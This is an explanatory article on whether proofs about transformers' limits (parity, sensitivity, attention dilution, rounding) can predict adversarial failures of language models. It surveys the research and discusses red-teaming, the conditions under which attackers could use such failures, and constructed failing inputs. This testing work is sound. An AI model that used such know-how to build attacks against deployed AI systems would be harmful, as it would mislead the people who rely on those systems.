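# Predicting adversarial failures from the theoretical limits of transformers

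## What is being predicted, and from what?

The transformer is the neural network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers study it in two fairly separate ways. Some train models and measure what they get right, while others define the network mathematically and prove what it can and cannot compute. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot tell whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), this was among the first formal tasks studied in this way. Later proofs cover counting, copying, telling similar inputs apart and following a long chain of steps.

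A proof that transformers must fail at some task holds for every model that fits its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet. That makes it attractive to people who look for weaknesses in AI systems before attackers do, because perhaps they can work out from the proof which inputs will make a real model err. Whether this works depends on what the proof assumes about the network and on what counts as an adversarial failure.

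### A fixed stack of layers

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often several characters long. Most proofs treat every symbol as a separate token, so their input differs slightly from what a commercial model receives. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard form of the computation. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without the positional encoding, a network in which every position can draw on every other would treat 11000 and 00011 alike.

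The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The main operation in each layer is attention, which moves information between positions. From its current vector each position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using matrices that training has set. Attention combines them in three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

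The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $y_i$ is the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, $y_i$ depends only on position $i$ and earlier positions.

At fixed scores, averaging over a longer input gives each position less weight. Suppose one position has a score of 2 and all the others have 0. That position gets 79% of the weight among three positions but only 7% among a hundred, where it would need a score of about 5.9 to get 79%. If the model's parameters keep scores below some limit, then a long enough input will leave any single position with almost no weight.

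Real models use this weighted average, which is called soft attention. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, in which each position copies the value from only the highest-scoring position. Hard attention is easier to analyse, but unlike soft attention, it cannot average over the whole input and so cannot compute a majority vote.

After attention, a small network processes each position's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the vectors that came in. After the final layer, the model produces one new token from the vector at the last position. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input adds more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps.

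Two details that look like housekeeping matter a great deal to the proofs. One is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector $v$ by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of its entries and dividing by their spread:

$$\frac{v - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries differ by very little, the division magnifies the difference, so a difference too small to affect the output can become large enough to determine it. The constant caps the magnification at $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is about 316 for $\epsilon = 0.00001$. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that when $\epsilon$ is above zero, the transformer in their model cannot compute any yes-or-no function of bits at all input lengths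 with a fixed margin of confidence, unless the function always gives the same answer. When $\epsilon$ is zero, their argument no longer holds. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave layer normalisation out of their formal model, but warn that it can change the power of the network "drastically".

The other detail is precision, the number of bits the network uses to store each number. When attention spreads its weight evenly over a million positions, each gets only 0.000001. As the input grows, a number format of fixed size eventually rounds such weights to zero. Theorists who want the network to average over inputs of any length therefore let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input size $n$, which gives about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Infinite precision would make the network much stronger, but most theorists reject it as unrealistic.

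All of this concerns a single forward pass. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought). Each token it writes is added to the input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. To find the parity of 11000, it could keep a running tally: odd, even, even, even, even. Each step needs only the previous entry and the next bit, and the number of steps grows with the input. With no bound on the number of steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, so a limit on a single forward pass does not carry over to a model that can write as many steps as it needs.

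### Parity, majority and sensitivity

Two functions of a bit string do most of the work in this field. Parity asks whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Majority asks whether there are more 1s than 0s. Take the string 11000 and flip each of its bits in turn:

| String | Number of 1s | Parity | More 1s than 0s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 (original) | 2 | even | no |
| 01000 | 1 | odd | no |
| 10000 | 1 | odd | no |
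| 11100 | 3 | odd | yes |
| 11010 | 3 | odd | yes |
| 11001 | 3 | odd | yes |

The sensitivity of a function on a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the correct answer. On 11000, parity has sensitivity 5, because every flip changes the answer, and majority has sensitivity 3. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length. For parity it equals the string length $n$, the highest value possible. For majority it is much lower, because only strings close to a tie have nonzero sensitivity. At length 5, 20 of the 32 strings have sensitivity 3 and the other 12 have sensitivity 0, so the average is just under 2. Majority's average sensitivity grows only with the square root of $n$ and is about 8 at 101 bits, compared with 101 for parity.

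The example string, 11000, comes from Sato (2026). *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* found that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the correct parity for every string of up to four bits but wrongly labeled 11000 as odd. The same model could write code to simulate fluid flow.

The theorem may not explain that error, because "transformers cannot do parity" can be a claim about expressivity or about learnability. Expressivity concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, and learnability concerns what training will find. An impossibility result about expressivity is stronger than one about learnability, since no amount of data or better training gets around it. A proof that suitable weights exist guarantees little in practice, because training may never find them.

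Parity shows the gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. Kövér and colleagues point out that transformers fail to learn parity, even though David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that transformers with layer normalisation can represent it. When Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, the models could not fit even their training data, which suggests an obstacle in the training process. Several theories had correctly predicted the failure, but they based the prediction on limits on expressivity, which are probably not the cause. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to parity's high sensitivity. If a transformer does fit a highly sensitive function, slight changes to its weights ruin the fit.

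To predict whether a failure will last, we need to know whether it comes from an obstacle to learning or a limit on expressivity. A better training method might remove an obstacle to learning, but only a change to the network, or to the way people use it, removes a limit on expressivity. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know that the model will fail.

### Two kinds of adversarial failure

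In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone constructs to make a model answer incorrectly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from this definition and describes two kinds of failure that can occur when someone slightly changes an input the model gets right. In an instability failure, the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. In an invariance failure, the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not.

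Most work on attacks concerns instability. The official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compiled, describes adversarial examples as inputs similar to the original that alter the model's prediction. Invariance failures have had less attention and several names. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call them "obstinate", and the other kind "fickle". Their examples come from a model that judges whether two questions mean the same. The model correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a rephrasing of it. When they replaced "digital" with "digitized", the model wrongly decided that the questions differed. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", it went on calling them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.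 (Tramèr and colleagues use "sensitivity-based" for the fickle kind. There the word describes an overreacting model, while in the proofs sensitivity is a property of the task.)

Theoretical limits apply most directly to invariance failures, because many of the proofs show that some change to the input barely affects the network's internal state, so the output stays the same. If a model gives the same answer to the parity question for two strings that differ in one bit, it must be wrong about exactly one of them, because the correct answers differ. This follows without knowing anything else about the model. More sensitive tasks have more pairs like this, in which a one-bit change alters the correct answer.

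The theorem does not predict instability in the same way. A bound on how far the output can move is, if anything, a guarantee against it. For parity, a single flip cannot produce an instability failure, because every flip changes the correct answer. Only an edit that preserves parity can, such as reordering 11000 into 10100. A model that cannot compute parity may well change its answer after such an edit, since it has to base its guess on something, but the theorem does not predict when.

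Image recognition offers a precedent for turning a proof of invariance into an attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no alteration within a set pixel distance could change its answer. They looked for alterations within that distance that changed the digit a person would see. The classifier agreed with human judges on 60% of the images their program produced and 12% of the images they made by hand. The designers had proved that the model's answer would stay the same within a region where the correct answer could change. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in text. Training the language model BERT to withstand synonym swaps cut the success rate of those attacks from 36% to 11%, but raised the success rate of antonym swaps from 56% to 63%.

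Larger language models also show invariance failures. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models on 50 well-known programming problems, replacing a pivotal word in each, such as "max" with "min", so that the task changed. Only 54% of the resulting programs departed from the solution to the original problem. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, because the test counted any program that failed the original checks as adapted, even if it was simply broken. Yet no theorem rules out a transformer that distinguishes "min" from "max". The models more likely reproduced familiar solutions from training, since they relied heavily on cues such as descriptive function names and were less likely to give the old answer when the name was hidden. Invariance failures are therefore only weak evidence of a computational limit, even though such a limit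 would produce them.

### When an attacker could use the failure

A single wrong answer is a curiosity. To be of use to an attacker, failures have to come from an input family, a rule that generates inputs of every size, and four conditions have to hold:

1. The rule can produce inputs at any size.
2. The attacker knows the correct answer to each.
3. The model errs on them reliably.
4. Someone gains from the error.

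The tasks in the theoretical literature meet the requirements on size and known answers almost by construction. Altabaa and colleagues define a task as a family of problems, one for each size, all covered by a single finite description, and a one-line program can compute the answers for parity. In other domains, correct answers are harder to establish. Tramèr and colleagues had to use a panel of people to determine whether an altered digit had become another digit, and they counted a success only if 70% of the panel agreed on the new label. Chen and colleagues had to assume that an antonym reverses the meaning that matters, which is usually but not always true.

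How reliably a model fails is harder to get from a proof. If a theorem shows that no transformer of some kind computes a function at every input size, it guarantees only one error at some size. A model that gets one string in a quadrillion wrong would be consistent with the theorem, but so rare an error would be useless to an attacker. Even a model that has lost track of the parity will be right on half the inputs if it guesses. The wording of the prompt can also change where a model starts to fail. Sato found that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, multiplied numbers up to 15 without a mistake under one prompt but made errors at 13 under another.

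Theory helps least in determining who gains from a failure. Vassilev and colleagues define an attack on a system's integrity as one that forces it to produce outputs that serve the adversary's objective, and they exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. Miscounting a string of bits does not in itself benefit anyone. Sato imagines a model in charge of a nuclear reactor that misreads the status flag 11000 and opens a door, but concedes that people rarely use language models directly for such simple problems. His better argument is that small problems are parts of larger ones, where an error in one step can spoil the result. An attacker would need some control over the input to a task that has money or security at stake and whose answer depends on a parity, a count or a long chain of dependent steps.

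### Why predict at all?

The usual way to find failures is red teaming, in which testers try attacks on a model and see what works. Testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs, since there are about 1.1 quadrillion bit strings of length 50 alone. High average accuracy also makes errors easy to miss. On multiplication up to 99 × 99, the largest Qwen2.5 model in Sato's tests answered 98.6% of problems correctly, so a tester who tried 20 of them at random would see no errors about three times in four. Sato instead checks every instance in order of size and reports the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which the model makes no mistake, which was 42 for this model. This method misses no errors within the range it checks, but the computation it needs grows so steeply with size that it works only for small problems.

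Defences have a similar weakness. Vassilev and colleagues observe that most are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they will keep working against new attacks. They still recommend adversarial testing because it makes attacks harder, but advise organisations with much at stake not to rely on it alone.

A theorem applies to every input in a family beyond some size, or to every model with a given design, but it seldom specifies the size. A large enough network can do any task restricted to short inputs, because it can store the answers as a table. There are only 32 binary strings of length 5, so a limit that applies only as $n$ grows can't explain why GPT-5.2 got one of them wrong.

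## Why is parity hard for attention?

Every bit of a string affects its parity, and attention can lose a bit in two ways. Under hard attention, the network may never copy anything from the bit's position. Under soft attention, the bit always contributes, but only as one term in an average that includes more terms as the string grows. Hahn (2019; journal version 2020) turned both observations into proofs in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn points out that parity also arises in evaluating a statement with many nested negations, because the result depends on whether their number is even or odd.

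Later work found ways around both proofs and built transformers that compute parity. Researchers then began to attribute trained models' failure at parity to learnability rather than expressivity.

### Hard attention can ignore most of the input

Hahn proved that for any transformer with hard attention, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the others, where $c$ does not grow with input length. Suppose the fixed symbols make up 10% of a million-bit string and $c$ is 1,000. Then 900,000 bits remain free, and at least 899,000 of them have no effect on the output. Flipping any one of these changes the parity but not the model's answer, which is an invariance failure.

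In the first layer, a head's score for a position depends on the symbol there, so each position has a maximum score that it reaches with a particular symbol. If the position with the largest maximum holds that symbol, the head copies from it regardless of the rest of the string, so fixing one bit is enough to control one head. But every position has its own heads, and fixing a separate bit for each of them would fix the whole string.

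Hahn avoids this problem by fixing bits at random. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of being fixed, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Each position then has a 5% chance of being fixed to its best symbol, and the chance that none of a head's top 200 positions is fixed this way is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.0035%. If at least one is, the head can never copy from a position below the top 200. In a long enough string, this will still fail for some heads, but the Lovász local lemma, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that some choice of fixed bits works for all heads at once. The lemma requires that each head's outcome depend on those of only a limited number of other heads, so Hahn first fixes the bits that too many heads rely on. Every vector in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so one can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the argument for each remaining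 layer.

An attacker would like to fill a tenth of the input with symbols that capture every head's attention, so that the rest no longer affects the output. But the proof shows only that such symbols exist, without identifying them, and real models use soft attention.

The argument does not apply to functions whose output can be determined by a few symbols. For example, a hard-attention head can check whether a string is all 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one. But no choice of 10% of the bits determines the majority, so the proof rules out majority as well as parity, although trained transformers learn majority well.

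### Soft attention dilutes each symbol

In a long input, even a strongly preferred position gets little weight under soft attention. If one token's score exceeds all the others by 5, its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

which is 0.60 at $n = 100$, about 0.13 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.0015 at $n = 100{,}000$.

Hahn's second proof tracks how changing one input symbol affects each layer. The change can stay large at the symbol's own position. It reaches every other position only through attention, multiplied by a weight of at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$ if all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. In the next layer, all the other positions have changed too, but each by only about $1/n$, and averaging them gives another change of about $1/n$. Since the number of layers is fixed, the vector at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by $n$.

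For a network with $L$ layers, the constant in Hahn's proof is at least $[2(1+e^{2A})]^{2L}$ times the difference between the two symbols' initial vectors. With two layers and attention scores that differ by at most 5 ($2A = 5$), that factor is about 8 billion, so the bound is not useful for inputs shorter than billions of symbols. A symbol's real influence may fade much sooner, but a tester cannot work out from the proof when it will.

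Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, do not have this problem. They can flip their state at every 1, so a single bit matters as much in a long string as in a short one.

A shrinking influence does not by itself make the answer wrong. A model that gives "odd" a probability of 50.001% for odd strings and 49.999% for even ones is always right. Hahn proved that a soft-attention model's confidence on parity falls towards that of a guess. Hahn notes that proving such a model must give wrong answers when it evaluates logical formulas would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

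### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, made use of this gap between being right and being confident. They wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that gets parity right for strings of every length. It adds a special token at the start, at position 0, and works in three steps, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the length including the extra token:

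1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly, which gives the share of 1s, $k/n$.
2. At each position $i$, the small network that follows attention compares $i/n$ with $k/n$. It marks position $k$ with the value $1/n$ and all other positions with 0.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

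When $n$ is even, the final number is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. For 11000, with $n = 6$, $k = 2$ and $c = 1$, this gives $-0.042$, so the network correctly answers "even" with a probability of 51%. At $n = 1{,}000$ the probability of the correct answer is 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no errors. If a system always outputs the likelier answer, it will be right every time, but if it draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, as language models often do, it might as well toss a coin.

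Layer normalisation can turn this tiny difference into a confident answer. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that produces the vector $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$ and normalises it. If the stabilising constant $\epsilon$ is zero, the first entry becomes $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, however small $s$ was. The output layer can then scale this entry to give any confidence below 100%. Hahn's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that no part of the network can magnify a difference by an unlimited factor.

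But every implementation Chiang and Cholak knew of sets $\epsilon$ above zero. At the common value of 0.00001, normalisation can magnify a value by at most 316 times. That would raise the 0.0000015 at $n = 1{,}000$ to at most 0.0005, for a probability of 50.01%. In their tests, normalisation with a positive $\epsilon$ made the network more confident, but its confidence still fell towards that of a random guess as the strings got longer.

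### An input that dilution predicts

Dilution can also cause wrong answers, even on a much easier task. Chiang and Cholak described a one-layer network for the function FIRST, which returns the first bit of a string. The network gives the first position a score advantage of $c$ and averages over all positions, counting each 1 as $+\tfrac12$ and each 0 (and the extra token) as $-\tfrac12$. It answers 1 if the result is positive.

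With $c = 5$, the first bit has as much weight as 148 other bits. The network gets a 999-bit string that begins with 1 right unless the remaining bits contain at least 148 more 0s than 1s, which happens in fewer than two in a million random strings. Random testing would almost certainly miss the error, but anyone who knows how the network works can easily write down an input that fails, such as a 1 followed by 998 zeros.

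Chiang and Cholak guessed that training might produce this network, and their experiments fit that guess. Transformers trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings. Models trained on shorter strings put less weight on the first position of a long string. Chiang and Cholak fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$. The first position's score advantage of 1 then becomes $\log n$, which gives it a weight of $n/(2n-1)$, just over half at any length. With this change, models trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits all reached perfect accuracy on 1,000-bit strings.

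Chiang and Cholak also tried the change on real text. They trained an English–Vietnamese translation system on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested it on longer ones. The change raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

### One layer is too few

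Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity with two layers, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that one layer cannot. The signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials in the input bits determine a one-layer transformer's decision. The average sensitivity of such a function can grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, while parity's is $n$. Majority's average sensitivity is close to the one-layer limit, and a single layer with a single head can compute majority.

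*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that an attention-only layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, no matter how long its vectors are or how precise its numbers are.

In the proof, each head's output is a fraction, and every term in its numerator and denominator depends on at most one bit. The denominators are positive, so multiplying through by them does not change the sign of the result. The network's decision is then the sign of a sum of products, each with $k$ factors. Each product depends on at most $k$ bits, so if the string has $k+1$ bits, every product leaves out at least one.

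We can add up this quantity over all strings, with a plus sign for even strings and a minus sign for odd ones. Flipping a bit that a product doesn't depend on leaves the product the same but reverses the sign in front of it, so the terms cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the network computed parity correctly, the total would be positive, so the network cannot compute parity.

A single attention-only layer with four heads must get the parity of at least one of the 32 five-bit strings wrong. Limits this exact are rare. This one does not explain GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000, since large models have many layers and do further processing after attention.

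Even with one layer, the processing applied to the output of the attention heads makes a difference. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) models this processing as a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $p$ and shows that computing the parity of $n$ bits with $h$ heads requires $hp \geq n/4$. For 1,000 bits and 10 heads, the degree must be at least 25. Hsu notes that parity is easy even for a single head if the processing can become more complex as the string grows.

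Using more layers also resolves the remaining objections to Chiang and Cholak's construction. Their position encoding, $i/n$, depends on the input length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) removed this dependence with a three-layer network in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* gives a four-layer network that also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in language models, and uses no layer normalisation.

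The four-layer network's output stays confident even on long inputs. Hahn's $1/n$ bound does not apply to it because its position vectors, and therefore its attention scores, grow with input length. Some entries in these vectors grow as the tenth power of the position, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Training is unlikely to produce anything like this, but the construction shows that limited depth alone does not make parity impossible.

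### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, but none learned parity under any of the settings they tested. They then varied the one weight in their construction that computes the share of 1s. The correct value of this weight is 1, and as they moved it away from 1, the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, rose and fell rapidly.

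The loss swings because a small error in the weight is multiplied by the number of ones. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network counts 501 and marks an odd position, so its answer is wrong. At 1.004 the count is 502, and the answer is right again. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss swings like this, the local slope gives almost no information about where the solution is.

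Perhaps a better construction would be easier to find. Hahn and Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that on long inputs every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function has the same weakness. Their proof starts from a trade-off:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}^2\big] \;\geq\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

On the left, $C$ grows with the size of the weights, and Blowup measures how much layer normalisation magnifies differences across all layers combined. On the right, $as_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity of the function and $H$ is the number of heads. The last term is negligible for long inputs. For parity, the first term on the right rises from 4.7 at 100 bits to 33 at 10,000 bits, so the network needs larger weights or stronger magnification as inputs get longer. For majority, the same term falls from 0.37 to 0.26,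 so longer inputs don't create this need.

Strong magnification is fragile because layer normalisation can magnify a difference 1,000 times only if the spread of the vector's entries is about 0.001. If a slight change to the weights raises the spread to 0.01, the magnification drops to 100 times and the network loses most of its sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output $T$ when a random nudge $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ moves the weights $\theta$:

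$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

If the correct outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, then for long enough inputs the sharpness is at least about $as_n(f)/n$, however small the nudge. For parity this ratio is 1, as large a change as replacing every output with 0. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The required input length depends on the size of the nudge, and the theorem does not specify that length.

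To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and measured the sharpness of those that learned the function. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and FIRST, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the runs that learned parity at 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell. Small transformers can therefore learn parity when all strings have the same short length, but the range of weights that compute it narrows as the strings get longer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that functions which combine more bits need larger weights and have sharper minima.

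In a second experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label all the strings. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap grew as the training data shrank. On unfamiliar strings, such models therefore lean towards invariance failures, in which they keep the same answer even though a one-bit change has altered the correct one.

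Altabaa and colleagues turn the theory into a rule for predicting failures. They classify a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, and easy otherwise, although they point out that "easy" only means "not hard". The rule applies only to yes-or-no functions of bits, with all strings equally likely.

### Random weights almost never compute parity

The average doesn't show how sensitivity varies across strings, so Kövér and colleagues look at the sensitivity profile, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. For 5-bit strings, every string has sensitivity 5 for parity and 1 for FIRST, while 12 of the 32 strings have sensitivity 0 for majority.

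Their main theorem concerns a transformer with random weights and $\epsilon = 0$. With probability 1, once $n$ is large enough, the function it computes has at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings with sensitivity zero, where $D$ is the length of the vectors and $L$ the number of layers. Parity has no such strings at any length. A random starting point for training therefore has zero probability of being a network that computes parity with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths.

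Sensitivity on a long string again depends on normalisation magnifying small differences, so the network needs a vector whose entries are almost equal just before normalisation. The longer the string, the closer the entries have to be. With random weights, $D$ entries rarely agree so closely. If the network is wide enough, the probability that they do falls so fast with length that the network can be sensitive at only finitely many lengths.

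Kövér and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of lower sensitivity than typical functions. When they generated random transformers and tested them on 100-bit strings, the great majority of strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it. On long inputs, 100% of random transformers have at least one string of sensitivity zero, compared with only about 63% of functions whose answer for each string is decided by a coin toss.

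Training does not pick weights at random. Kövér and colleagues cite work that links the share of all possible weights that fit the target to how well a trained network generalises, but they concede that the link to actual training is not exact. FIRST shows that it can be loose. Like parity, FIRST has no strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem puts the two in the same class. Yet every transformer they trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly.

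The theorem also applies only to long inputs. Hahn and Rofin give the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, as $D = 4{,}096$ and $L = 32$, which makes the exponent about 59. At 100 bits, the formula would require $10^{118}$ strings of sensitivity zero, but only about $10^{30}$ strings exist. The guarantee therefore can't hold below about 535 bits, and the actual minimum length may be far greater.

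### Where the theorems prove too much

Kövér and colleagues' theorem for $\epsilon$ above zero, as in real models, rules out all functions except constant ones. The proof takes two strings that differ in one bit and have different correct answers. To separate them with a fixed margin $\xi$, the model's outputs must differ by at least $2\xi$. But each layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor, so the outputs differ by at most a constant divided by $n$, which is less than $2\xi$ for large enough $n$.

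This theorem applies to majority as well as parity, yet Kövér and colleagues' models also learned majority perfectly at 100 bits. These results are compatible because the constant is so large. The bound on magnification is $(1 + 1/\sqrt{\epsilon})^L$, and it is used twice in the proof. For 32 layers and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, this contributes a factor of about $10^{160}$, so no input will ever be long enough for the guarantee to take effect.

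For majority, the proof at least shows where failures would begin. Only strings next to a tie are sensitive, so the margin must shrink there first. They make up about 16% of random strings at 100 bits but only 1.6% at 10,000. A model that failed on all of them at 10,000 bits would still score over 98% on a random test, so testers should construct near-ties deliberately.

The theories disagree about three simple functions, which makes it possible to compare them with what training achieves:

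| | Parity | Majority | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, all lengths | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Soft attention, $\epsilon > 0$, fixed margin at all lengths | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Random weights, $\epsilon = 0$, fixed margin at all lengths | almost surely missed | no prediction | almost surely missed |
| Average sensitivity | hard | not hard | not hard |
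| Models trained and tested at 100 bits | not learned | learned | learned |

Only average sensitivity matches the last row. But three functions are a small sample, and other results fit less well. Kövér and colleagues also trained models on the parity of 5, 10, 20 or 50 chosen bits out of 100, and report patterns similar to those for full parity. The parity of 5 bits has an average sensitivity of 5 however long the string is, so under the theory it does not count as hard. The difficulty may lie in finding the right bits, since there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 out of 100. However, Hahn and Rofin cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned such functions well.

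Average sensitivity also does not predict the models' failure on FIRST when the test strings are much longer than the training strings. The dilution behind Hahn's $1/n$ bound was the better predictor.

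## When do two different inputs look the same to the model?

Dilution affects other tasks besides parity. If two inputs produce the same final vector at the last position, the model gives them the same answer on every task, including those where the correct answers differ. A tester who could predict such pairs would therefore not need a separate theory for each task.

Two papers prove that some pairs of inputs become harder for the model to tell apart as they get longer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, call this effect representational collapse and prove it for inputs that differ by one extra copy of the last token. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a broader result for inputs of equal length that differ in a small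 share of their tokens. The two papers' experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether models lose early or late symbols first.

### How rounding can erase a symbol

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ ones and a single zero, and the value at each position is simply the digit. The average is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A string of ones alone gives exactly 1. The two results always differ in exact arithmetic, but many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.99609375, so any number from the halfway point, 0.998046875, up to 1 rounds to 1. The average reaches that point at $n = 511$. For $n \ge 511$, the head's output is the same with or without the zero, so later layers cannot recover the zero from it.

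Telling two lengths apart is harder still. The average of 18 ones and a zero is 0.9474, and the average of 19 ones and a zero is 0.95. In bfloat16, both round to 0.94921875.

These thresholds depend on how the network encodes the digits, because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1. If the head gave each digit 0 the value 1 and each digit 1 the value 0, the average would be $1/(n+1)$, which is distinct from 0 in bfloat16 at any realistic length. The averages for neighbouring lengths would still begin to round to the same number at about 200 symbols. Training could produce either encoding, so the figure of 511 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict where a particular model will fail.

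### One more copy of the last token

Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with the same sequence plus another copy of its last token. They prove that the difference between the two final vectors shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

The proof follows the last position through one layer. The extra copy of the last token gets an attention weight of at most a constant divided by $n$. Each layer also adds its result to the incoming vector, which is the same for both inputs because their last tokens are identical. Without the repetition, this vector could keep the two inputs apart. The remaining difference is that every earlier token is one step further from the end. Barbero and colleagues assume that positional information fades to zero with distance, so for most tokens the extra step hardly changes the score. The two weighted averages therefore converge, and the same argument applies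 to the next layer.

The proof depends on that assumption. If the scores alternated between 1 and 0 along the sequence and a shift by one position swapped them, 46% of the attention weight would move to different positions, however long the input was.

Many current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which may not satisfy the assumption. RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. The fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token, so one more step can change the score of even a distant token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also found heads in Google's open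 model Gemma 7B that attend to the token just before the current one. RoPE can still weaken attention with distance on average, according to *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), but that is not enough for the proof.

In an appendix to the collapse paper, Barbero and colleagues concede that RoPE may not always meet their condition, and they point to their experiments instead. In a simulation of a single untrained layer with random queries and keys, the final vectors converged under all four ways of handling position they tried.

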